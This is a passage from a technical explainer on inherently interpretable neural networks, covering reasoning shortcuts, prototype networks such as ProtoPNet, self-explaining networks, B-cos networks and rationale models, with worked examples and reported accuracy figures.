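The probability of the correct sum is therefore 0.62, and training adjusts the network to increase it. Adding 0.01 to the probability of "3" for the first picture would increase the probability of the correct sum by 0.008, while adding 0.01 to "8" would increase it by only 0.002. The adjustment favours 3, even though the first picture has no label.

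Across the whole data set, the rule is enough to identify every digit. A sum of 0 is possible only if both pictures show 0. Once the network recognises 0, it can learn 1 from pairs that sum to 1, and so on up to 9. After training, the program can explain any answer by listing the digits and the addition, and the addition itself is always correct. The drawback is that exact calculation becomes slow for complicated programs, even though the software reuses intermediate results. Two four-digit numbers already have 100 million possible combinations of digits.

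### Correct sums from wrong digits

The rule doesn't always determine what the concepts mean. Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of examples, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network could read every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. It would then calculate 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, and get every training example right. But given a 3 and a 4, it would calculate 2 + 3 and answer 5 instead of 7.

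Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The rules hold and the answers are correct, but the concepts have the wrong meanings. In this example the network can read a 2 as any digit a from 0 to 5, as long as it reads a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. Only one of these six readings is right, but all six fit the data perfectly, so accuracy on the training task doesn't show which one the network learned.

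More data of the same kind won't help, and with some rules even complete data aren't enough. For example, if the only digits are 0 and 1 and the program checks whether two digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will still give the right answer every time.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed when shortcuts arise and what removes them. In one example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two will still stop whenever it should. But if the same network later controls an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it could mistake pedestrians for red lights and fail to stop for them.

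The simplest protection is to label some of the concepts. In the example with three digits, labelling a few pictures of 2 fixes a at 2, which determines the other digits. Adding a different kind of task can also work. For example, adding examples of 3 + 4 = 7 would leave only the correct reading.

The network's design also affects which wrong readings are possible. If it read both pictures together instead of one at a time, it could label the first digit 0 and the second with the whole sum. Another method makes the network redraw each picture from the digit it has read. This would detect the reading in which 2 and 4 both become 3, because a single drawing can't match both. The other four wrong readings would go undetected, because they give each digit a different label.

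### Rules as a penalty

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016, put the rules into the training objective. Each statement gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and arithmetic replaces the usual logical operations. One common formula for "if A, then B" is:

truth of the rule = 1 − A + A × B

For example, one rule might be that a raven has black wings. If the network gives "raven" a value of 0.9 and "wing is black" a value of 0.3, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.37. Training adds the shortfall from 1, which is 0.63, to the loss as a penalty for breaking the rule.

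The network can reduce the penalty by raising its estimate for the black wing or by lowering its estimate that the bird is a raven. Lowering "raven" to 0.4 raises the rule's truth to 0.72, even if the bird is a raven. Labels for the birds or the wings can prevent this, but the rule alone doesn't show which estimate is wrong, so reasoning shortcuts are possible here too.

A penalty also offers a weaker guarantee than a program. DeepProbLog uses its rule to calculate every answer, while the penalty in a Logic Tensor Network affects only what the network learns. The trained network can still identify a new bird as a raven with white wings, so reading the rule doesn't show whether a particular answer obeyed it.

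## Deciding by comparison with stored examples

A concept bottleneck needs a list of named properties, and usually labels for them. A prototype network instead uses patches stored from its training photographs. To learn to identify birds, for example, it needs only the species of each bird, with no labels for heads or wings.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), the design that most later ones modify.

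### From picture to answer

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary image network, which reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell gets a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each bird species has ten prototypes.

For every prototype, the model calculates the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells by adding up the squared differences between their numbers. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

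similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The model keeps only each prototype's highest score, so a matching head can be anywhere in the picture. A final layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

An invented model with three prototypes illustrates the arithmetic. Each vector has two numbers, ε is 0.0001, and the picture has three patches: a head at (0.9, 0.2), a wing at (0.3, 0.8) and a branch at (0.1, 0.1).

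| Prototype | Vector | d² to head | d² to wing | d² to branch | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sparrow's head | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| House sparrow's wing | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 3.3 |
| Tree sparrow's head | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

If each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1, the house sparrow gets 4.6 + 3.3 = 7.9 points and the tree sparrow gets 1.6. The model turns these totals into a probability of 99.8% for the house sparrow. A real ProtoPNet gives every species the same number of prototypes. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker got 6.5 points for its head and 4.4 for its wing.

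Anyone can check this sum, as they can a scoring system, but the vectors come from an ordinary image network, and how it produced them can't be followed.

### Pulling patches together and pushing them apart

Training adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, using this objective:

classification loss + λ₁ × distance to own species − λ₂ × distance to other species

The first distance is the smallest d² between any patch of the picture and any prototype of the correct species. The second is the smallest d² between any patch and a prototype of any other species. Both are averaged over the training pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, retrained ProtoPNet with weights of 0.8 and 0.08. With those weights, the two distance terms for the house sparrow above add up to 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.08 × 0.25 = −0.012. Training can lower this total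 further by moving the bird's head closer to the house sparrow's prototype or away from the tree sparrow's. The branch has no effect, because only the nearest patch counts.

During this stage the final layer has fixed weights of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. A later stage adjusts only these weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments such as "this is a house sparrow because it doesn't look like a tree sparrow".

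### Turning a prototype into a picture

After the first stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers, and it may not match any photograph. An earlier prototype model used a second network to turn its prototypes into images, but according to Chen and colleagues, the images were unrealistic when the training data were natural photographs.

ProtoPNet solves this by projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of the same species. The prototype is then identical to the vector of a real patch, so the model can display that patch.

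Projection can change the scores. Suppose the nearest real patch to the house sparrow's wing prototype is at (0.3, 0.5). The prototype's distance to the new bird's wing then rises from 0.04 to 0.09, and its similarity falls from 3.3 to 2.5. The house sparrow's total falls to 7.1, but the answer stays the same.

Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct answer if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least about 14 points, so the proof covers only pictures where the correct species leads by a wide margin. In practice, the final adjustment of the weights can recover some lost accuracy.

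Some prototypes show the background instead of the bird. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, note that such prototypes defeat the aim of learning parts of the object. ProtoPNet can remove them automatically, because the training patches nearest to a prototype of sky or foliage usually come from several species.

### Accuracy with and without prototypes

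Chen and colleagues used the same collection of 200 bird species as the concept bottleneck experiments. They trained six image networks with and without prototypes:

| Image network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

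Using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it for the two VGG networks. On photographs of 196 car models, accuracy differed by at most three points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on birds and 91.4% on cars, but tripled the number of prototypes used for each answer.

The bird results in the table are for photographs cropped to the bird, using outlines supplied with the data. On full photographs, three single ProtoPNets classified only 73% to 76% correctly. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) points out that bird pictures also suit the method because the parts are well defined and recur across pictures. The loss of accuracy can be much larger on other kinds of images. For 37 breeds of cats and dogs, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 80.9% for ProtoPNet and 91.0% for an ordinary network.

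### When the network and the viewer see different likenesses

A displayed pair of patches is a good explanation only if the network's similarity score is based on the same features that make the patches look similar to the viewer. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore argue that a network should score two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They showed that a network can give a high score to patches that look different to people and a low score to patches that look alike.

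First they took correctly classified pictures of birds and changed the pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the picture. In one picture, a prototype of a bird's head first matched the pictured bird's head, but after the change it matched the stomach with an even higher score. The model still named the right species. Across 200 pictures, they could move the best match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of them with one network and 93% with another.

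Training on deliberately altered pictures reduced these rates to 34% and 27%. It also reduced accuracy on normal pictures by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

Such changes don't happen by accident, so the other experiment matters more for everyday use. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which barely changed how they looked, and left the other 100 species alone. Three models classified 80% to 82% of the test pictures correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. The similarity scores of the matching prototypes also dropped sharply without the compression.

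Every compressed picture in training showed one of the same 100 species, so traces of compression could help identify the species. Yet the explanations showed matching heads and wings and gave no sign that compression mattered. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed a random half of all training pictures, accuracy was 75% to 78% whether or not the test pictures were compressed. This made the scores steadier but did not fully solve the problem.

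These explanations are faithful to the final sum because the model used those prototypes and scores, but they mislead readers about why the patches matched. Hoffmann and colleagues consider prototypes useful but worry about medical images, where a strange match is harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, reports that ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses agreed with a radiologist's view. This is encouraging, but a convincing match could still depend partly on traces left by a particular scanner.

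Even without such traces, a matching head doesn't show whether its colour or its shape produced the score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains ProtoPNet's prototypes with a further method after training, so it adds a post-hoc explanation to an integrated one. LucidPPN, a 2025 design, instead processes colour separately from shape and texture.

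### Evidence outside the box

To mark the matching part of a picture, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the picture's size and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest values. But the similarity in a grid cell can depend on pixels far outside that rectangle, because each layer of the image network combines information from neighbouring areas.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the box contains all the evidence by changing only pixels outside it, choosing changes that lower the strongest prototype's score. If the box did contain all the evidence, the score couldn't change. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the bird data, ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. Here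 the explanation itself is unfaithful because it leaves out pixels that affected the answer.

Sacha and colleagues address this with spatial alignment during training. They pass each picture through the network twice, hiding everything outside the box the second time, and add a penalty for any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise, so that the network learns to use smaller areas. They report that this reduces the problem in existing models. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) also changes the display, by calculating exactly which pixels can influence each vector. Networks whose vectors depend on small areas are easier to explain this way, but areas that are too small can reduce accuracy.

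### Fewer and shared prototypes

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, which makes 2,000 to inspect, and many are near-duplicates. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, so that several species can use the same one. ProtoTree arranges prototypes as the questions in a decision tree. ProtoPool gives each species a set of slots, and training gradually settles which prototype from a common pool fills each slot. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the picture from its highest similarity, which favours prototypes that match one small area.

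*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) compares these designs on accuracy and purity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently a prototype matches the same labelled body part:

| Design | Accuracy on birds | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 |

ProtoTree and ProtoPool are more accurate than ProtoPNet, but their prototypes are less consistent. A shorter list of prototypes is easier to read, though it doesn't help much if the same prototype matches a head in some pictures and a wing in others.

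PIP-Net addresses this by first training its network, without species labels, to assign similar patches to the same prototype. Its purity is 0.92, partly because it uses a finer grid of 28 by 28 cells. When Janusz and colleagues gave it the usual 7 by 7 grid and kept most of its image network fixed, purity fell to 0.35. PIP-Net also omits projection, so its prototypes need not correspond to any real training patch.

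Mixed prototypes can also be repaired afterwards. *Personalized Interpretability* describes splitting in two a prototype that matched both a bird's head and its wing. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

### Transformers and the results of 2026

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProtoViT, which adapts prototypes to these models. Each prototype consists of several small parts that can shift position, so it can still match a bird that has turned its head or spread its wings.

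ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, works with both transformers and older networks. It leaves a trained image network unchanged and learns a codebook, a fixed list of prototypes that summarise the patch vectors the network produces. A new final layer with no negative weights computes the answer from similarities to these prototypes.

OPAL instead fixes the prototypes before training. Carretero and colleagues reserve five outputs for each species and make all the outputs compete for each cell of the grid, so that different outputs respond to different parts. Training needs only the classification loss, with no projection. People see the patches that activate each output most strongly, but the prototype is no longer a stored example.

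| Design | Image network | Birds: with / without prototypes | Cars: with / without prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small (transformer) | 85.4% / 86.9% | 91.8% / 89.9% |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small (transformer) | 86.9% / 86.9% | 91.0% / 89.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% / 88.4% | 92.6% / 92.4% |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% / 84.2% | 90.3% / 87.8% |

OPAL appears to be more accurate than the ordinary network on birds, but Janusz and colleagues got 88.4% from the same type of network that scored 84.2% for Carretero and colleagues. The two teams trained it differently, which affected accuracy more than the prototypes did. A safer conclusion is that prototypes now reduce accuracy only slightly on these data. ProtoQuant also came within three percentage points of the ordinary network on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, where earlier prototype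 networks had performed poorly.

A model limited to short explanations needs extra training to stay accurate. With its full codebook, one version of ProtoQuant identified about 87.8% of birds correctly. Limiting it to ten prototypes per species cut its accuracy to 67.2%, and further training raised it to 86.1%.

Newer designs also depend less on pixels outside the box. In Sacha and colleagues' test, the strongest score fell by 2.9% for ProtoViT and by only 0.07% for the transformer version of ProtoQuant. ProtoQuant's box still moved almost as much as ProtoPNet's, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to the way such boxes are drawn. Steadier scores also don't make the models' judgments of likeness more human. ProtoQuant's prototypes have a purity of 0.47, barely higher than the original ProtoPNet's 0.44.

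## Networks that output their own feature weights

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the self-explaining neural network (SENN). Unlike a prototype network, whose prototypes and final weights are fixed during training, a SENN calculates a new set of weights for every input. It might put most of the weight on late payments for one loan applicant and on debts for the next, which an additive model with fixed curves cannot do.

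### A weighted sum with changing weights

One part of a SENN turns the input x into a short list of features, h(x). Another part reads the same input and produces a weight for each feature, θ(x). The answer is their weighted sum:

score = θ₁(x) × h₁(x) + θ₂(x) × h₂(x) + …

For a loan, the features can simply be the facts in the application. Suppose the lender scales them so that the applicant's three late payments become 0.6, debts of 45% become 0.45 and six years in the job become 0.3. If the network produces weights of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.8, the risk score is:

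(1.5 × 0.6) + (1.0 × 0.45) − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.90 + 0.45 − 0.24 = 1.11

The applicant can see that late payments contributed 0.90, the largest share.

This format alone guarantees very little. The output of any black box that gives the applicant 1.11 could be written as 1.85 × 0.6, with weights of zero for debts and years in the job. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that a model with unrestricted weights is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they add restrictions to the training objective.

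### What each term in the loss does

The full objective has three terms:

task error + λ × stability term + ξ × reconstruction error

The task error trains the network to give correct answers. The reconstruction error matters when the network has to learn its own features, as it does for pictures. A decoder, another small network, tries to rebuild the input from the features, and the error is large if the features have lost too much information. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also train the network to use only a few features for each input, so that the features overlap less.

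The stability term makes the weights describe how the score behaves near the input:

stability term = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

Here the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes as each input changes, and J(x) lists the same rates for each feature. Multiplying J(x) by the weights gives the gradient the score would have if the weights stayed fixed. When the features are the inputs themselves, the term compares the gradient with the weights.

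Suppose the applicant's debts rise from 0.45 to 0.46. With fixed weights, the score would rise by 0.01. But if the extra debt also makes the network lower the weight on late payments from 1.50 to 1.48, that change takes 0.012 off the score, which falls overall. The explanation would show debts counting against the applicant even though slightly more debt would help. The stability term penalises this mismatch. It also penalises the 1.85 trick, unless small changes in debts and years in the job don't affect the score.

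### Similar applicants with different reasons

Now suppose a second applicant has almost identical records, with the same three features after rounding, but the network produces weights of 0.2, 2.6 and −0.8:

(0.2 × 0.6) + (2.6 × 0.45) − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 + 1.17 − 0.24 = 1.05

The scores are nearly the same, but the main reason is now debt. One fewer late payment would lower the first feature by 0.2. According to the weights, that would lower the first applicant's score by 0.30 and the second's by only 0.04. Both sums are correct, but neither applicant could safely act on the explanation, because a tiny change in their records might replace it with the other applicant's.

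The stability term discourages such jumps only indirectly. It measures the net effect of the changing weights on the score, and here the changes of −0.78 for late payments and +0.72 for debts nearly cancel. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the term a proxy for a condition that was hard to enforce directly, and they measured stability separately.

### What stability cost in accuracy

Their measure searches the neighbourhood of an input for the worst case of this ratio:

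change in weights / change in features

The straight-line distance between the two applicants' weights is about 2.06. If their features differ by 0.01, the ratio of the weight difference to the feature difference is 206. For a model with fixed weights, this ratio is always 0.

SENN was consistently more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other post-hoc methods in the comparison. The search for each method's worst case was also a stricter test for SENN, because it could follow gradients there but had only 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for each of the others. In one example from the COMPAS data, two people differed only in whether their records listed them as African American, and the network trained with the stability term gave them consistent explanations.

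On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, SENN's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the stability term to 98.7% with the strongest setting. On the COMPAS and breast-cancer data, the term often improved accuracy, probably because it also limited overfitting. SENN reached 82.0% on COMPAS, against 78.5% for logistic regression. These figures are not comparable with the 66% for CORELS, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe their labels as the commercial tool's own risk scores and removed records that conflicted with most of their duplicates.

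Those are easy tasks for a neural network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, SENN classified only 78.6% of images correctly, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of its size.

### Features without names and weights without reasons

When a SENN learns its own features, people must infer what each one means from the training pictures that activate it most strongly. In a network trained on digits, one feature seemed to represent diagonal strokes, because most of its pictures were 7s. On CIFAR-10, the features mostly reflected dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This helps someone looking for the fault, but it relies on a guess that the feature measures "blue and smooth".

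A network's learned features can also change while its answer and weights stay the same. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered a picture of a 9 so that its features resembled those of a 2. The network still answered 9, and its weights barely changed. They then attacked an early prototype network whose final weights are fixed, which gives it a perfect stability score of 0. After the attack, a picture of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0, though the network still answered 2. The stability measure misses such attacks because it tracks only the weights.

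An exact sum also doesn't show how its weights were calculated. Suppose the lender's explanation lists three features, but the part of the network that calculates the weights also receives the applicant's postcode. It could raise the weight on late payments for people from certain areas. The applicant couldn't tell from "late payments: 0.90" that the number depended on their postcode. The stability term discourages this but doesn't rule it out, because the trained network can still incur some penalty if that reduces its errors.

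This is a serious weakness, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of the model's capacity into the part that calculates the weights. They tested faithfulness by setting individual weights to zero and checking how far the predicted probability fell. But removing a term from a sum always changes the sum by the value of that term, so the test gives little evidence of how the network chose the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* warns more generally that having a separate structure for contributions does not make them meaningful, since the values may still reflect spurious correlations or interactions between features.

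### B-cos networks

*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) removes the separate part that calculates the weights. It changes the units throughout an image network so that, for any picture, the network's whole computation reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels.

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit scales its weight vector to length 1, which gives ŵ, and multiplies the usual sum by an extra factor:

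output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B at 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, while a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.25. The unit therefore responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

For a given input, the extra factor is just a number, so the unit is still multiplying each input by a weight. Take a picture of two pixels, p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, and B = 2. The first layer has one unit for each pixel. Their cosines with the picture are 0.6 and 0.8, so they output 0.6p = 0.36 and 0.8q = 0.64. A final unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 has a cosine of 0.99 with those two outputs, which turns its weights into about 0.595 and 0.793. Substituting one layer into the next gives:

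score = (0.595 × 0.6)p + (0.793 × 0.8)q = 0.36p + 0.63q = 0.21 + 0.51 = 0.72

A network with a hundred layers reduces in the same way, by multiplying one weight matrix per layer. The pixels' contributions add up exactly to the score.

For each input, many ordinary networks also reduce to a weighted sum plus a constant from their bias terms. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in some networks this constant, which is not attributed to any pixel, accounted for most of the difference between the two leading classes. Their B-cos versions of convolutional networks have no bias terms.

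The weights also look different. A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights line up with the input. Training for high scores on the correct class therefore aligns the weights with patterns typical of that class. Böhle and colleagues displayed the final weights as colours and found that the weights resembled the object in the photograph. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs (data made of connected points), notes that the weights of ordinary networks generally have no such meaning.

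### Results on ImageNet

Böhle and colleagues converted a wide range of image networks and trained them on ImageNet:

| Network | B-cos version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0% | 70.3% |
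| Vision transformer, base | 74.4% | 75.3% |

B-cos versions of older designs and larger transformers are only slightly less accurate than the ordinary versions, but the smallest transformer loses ten percentage points. For the convolutional networks with standard training, the gap disappeared when the ordinary versions also had no bias terms, so removing those terms probably reduced accuracy more than the alignment did. The first B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

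The explanations were tested on a grid of nine photographs, each from a different class. In a good explanation of the evidence for one class, the positive contributions should fall inside the matching photograph. In the B-cos ResNet-50's own explanations, 90% of them did. Integrated Gradients, a popular post-hoc method, placed about 58% there on the same network and 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50. Spreading the contributions evenly would give 11%.

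Raising B makes the explanations more precise but the network less flexible. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.8% with B at 1.25 to 92.4% with B at 2.5, both far above SENN's 78.6%.

An explanation can be complete and still confusing. Some B-cos networks used the edges of a picture to raise every class's score, then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. Their explanations correctly highlighted the edges but gave people little information about the object. In B-cos transformers, the pixels' contributions do not quite account for the whole score, because part of it comes from added information about each patch's position.

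The weights also describe what each pixel contributed, which may differ from the effect of changing it. In the two-pixel example, p has a weight of 0.36, so raising it by 0.01 would add 0.0036 to the score if the weights stayed fixed. It adds about 0.0041 because the weights change too. SENN's stability term is meant to reduce this kind of discrepancy, but B-cos networks have no such term.

### From pictures to text

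Early B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) showed how to convert image networks that were already trained. This took a fraction of the training, and the converted networks were often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to BERT and two similar language models by removing the bias terms, replacing the ordinary units with B-cos ones, and training the models to classify text. The explanation gives each word's contribution to the chosen class.

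Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews, from 94.1% to 89.9%. Extra training on unlabelled text before the final task raised film-review accuracy to 91.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by hiding the words that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They hid between 10% and 90% of the words and averaged the results, in percentage points:

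| Text | B-cos explanation | Best post-hoc method, same B-cos model | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 64.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| Film reviews | 75.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Hate speech | 59.7 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because a different model may react differently to hidden words. The B-cos explanations still do better there, though by a smaller margin on news and reviews. Another test joined texts of different classes and checked where the contributions fell. In that test, a post-hoc method on ordinary BERT beat the B-cos explanations on film reviews, 71.3% to 70.3%.

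Concentrating on fewer words can make a model more biased. In the hate-speech data, annotators had labelled 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" as toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them toxic, the B-cos version with B at 1.5 labelled 57%, and a version with B at 2.5 labelled 74%. The explanations make this bias easier to spot but don't correct it. Wang and colleagues tested only models that classify text, so their results don't show whether the method works for models that generate it.

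### Fixed weights and masks in newer designs

Two designs from 2026 do not use weights that change with the input. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes DeepIn, which places a table of learned weights in front of an ordinary deep network. Each row combines the inputs into one new quantity, such as 0.7 × late payments + 0.5 × debts. A penalty pushes whole rows and columns to zero. A column of zeros means the network ignores that input, and a row of zeros means it needs one fewer combination.

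Tan and colleagues also provide significance tests for the remaining inputs and combinations, which is unusual for a neural network. On medical data about Alzheimer's disease, they report 30% lower error than other networks that select their inputs. But the deep network behind the table is as opaque as any other. A lender could learn that late payments matter and which combination includes them, but not how that combination led to a particular refusal.

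*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, which adapts prototypes to tables of data about suspicious files, websites and network traffic. Each prototype has a fixed mask that selects a few features, such as the numbers of links and images on a web page. To explain an answer, XSEC adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes of the chosen class, each multiplied by its prototype's similarity score. The answer also depends on the other prototypes and on the final layer's weights, so the explanation leaves out part of the calculation.

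XSEC averaged 97.3% accuracy across five security tasks. Shreekumar and colleagues also report 100% stability, meaning that the same input always gets the same explanation. Any trained network without random steps passes that test, even a SENN that gives different reasons to two nearly identical loan applicants. They do limit how sharply XSEC's internal representation can change with its input, which should make explanations for similar inputs more consistent, but the stability score doesn't measure this.

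## Networks that select the evidence they use

A rationale model first discards most of the input, then computes its answer from the part it keeps, which is called the rationale. Self-explaining networks and B-cos networks, by contrast, can use every part of the input.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built such a model for text from two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks each word as kept or dropped. A predictor then produces the answer from the kept words alone. The training data contain only texts and their correct answers, with no labels showing which words to keep.

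### The price of a word

The two networks train together to minimise this cost:

squared error + λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches

A switch is any point where the selection starts or stops. In one beer review, the rationale for a five-star rating for appearance was the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". With λ₁ at 0.0003 and λ₂ at 0.0006, which are typical of the values Lei and colleagues used, the total penalty for this phrase is 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.003. Six scattered words would need twelve switches, which raises the total to 0.009. The second penalty therefore favours readable phrases.

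The selector either keeps a word or drops it, which makes it hard to train for the same reason as a decision tree's thresholds. A tiny change to the selector's parameters usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the loss gives no direction for improvement. Trying every selection is also impossible, because a 145-word review has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections.

Lei and colleagues get round this by having the selector produce probabilities. Training samples a few selections, calculates the loss for each, and makes low-loss selections more likely. Suppose the selector keeps the word "muddy" with probability 0.5, and the total loss is 0.01 with the word and 0.05 without it. The slope of the average loss with respect to that probability is −0.04. The estimator multiplies each loss by the slope of the logarithm of the probability of the choice made, which is +2 for keeping the word and −2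 for dropping it. One draw therefore gives either +0.02 or −0.10. These average −0.04, the correct slope, but half of the draws have the wrong sign, so training is noisy.

Later versions replace the hard choice with a smooth one. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) uses the Gumbel trick, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and turns them into values between 0 and 1 that change gradually with the scores. This made training faster and more stable. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) uses variables that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or any value in between, and reports lower prediction error on the beer reviews than the sampling method.

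### The beer reviews

The reviews come from a website whose users rate a beer's look, smell and palate separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. They tested on 994 reviews in which people had marked which aspect each sentence discusses. Precision is the share of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect.

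| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model (SVM) | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector, each word chosen separately | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, each choice affected by earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All four methods kept 13% to 14% of the text for look and 7% for the other two aspects. The best predictor using the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of just under half a star out of five. A model that kept only a few words came close to that error.

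The precision figures are slightly inflated because a selected "the" counts as correct if it is in the right sentence. A second test, which did not depend on marked sentences, required the model to find similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The ranking score was 54.6 with about 12% of the words, compared with 53.0 with the full body of the question and 60.0 with the title alone. Dropping irrelevant detail seems to have improved the score over using the full body.

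### A comma that means "positive"

The design prevents dropped words from reaching the predictor. But the selector processes every word, so its choice of which words to keep can still pass on information from the whole text.

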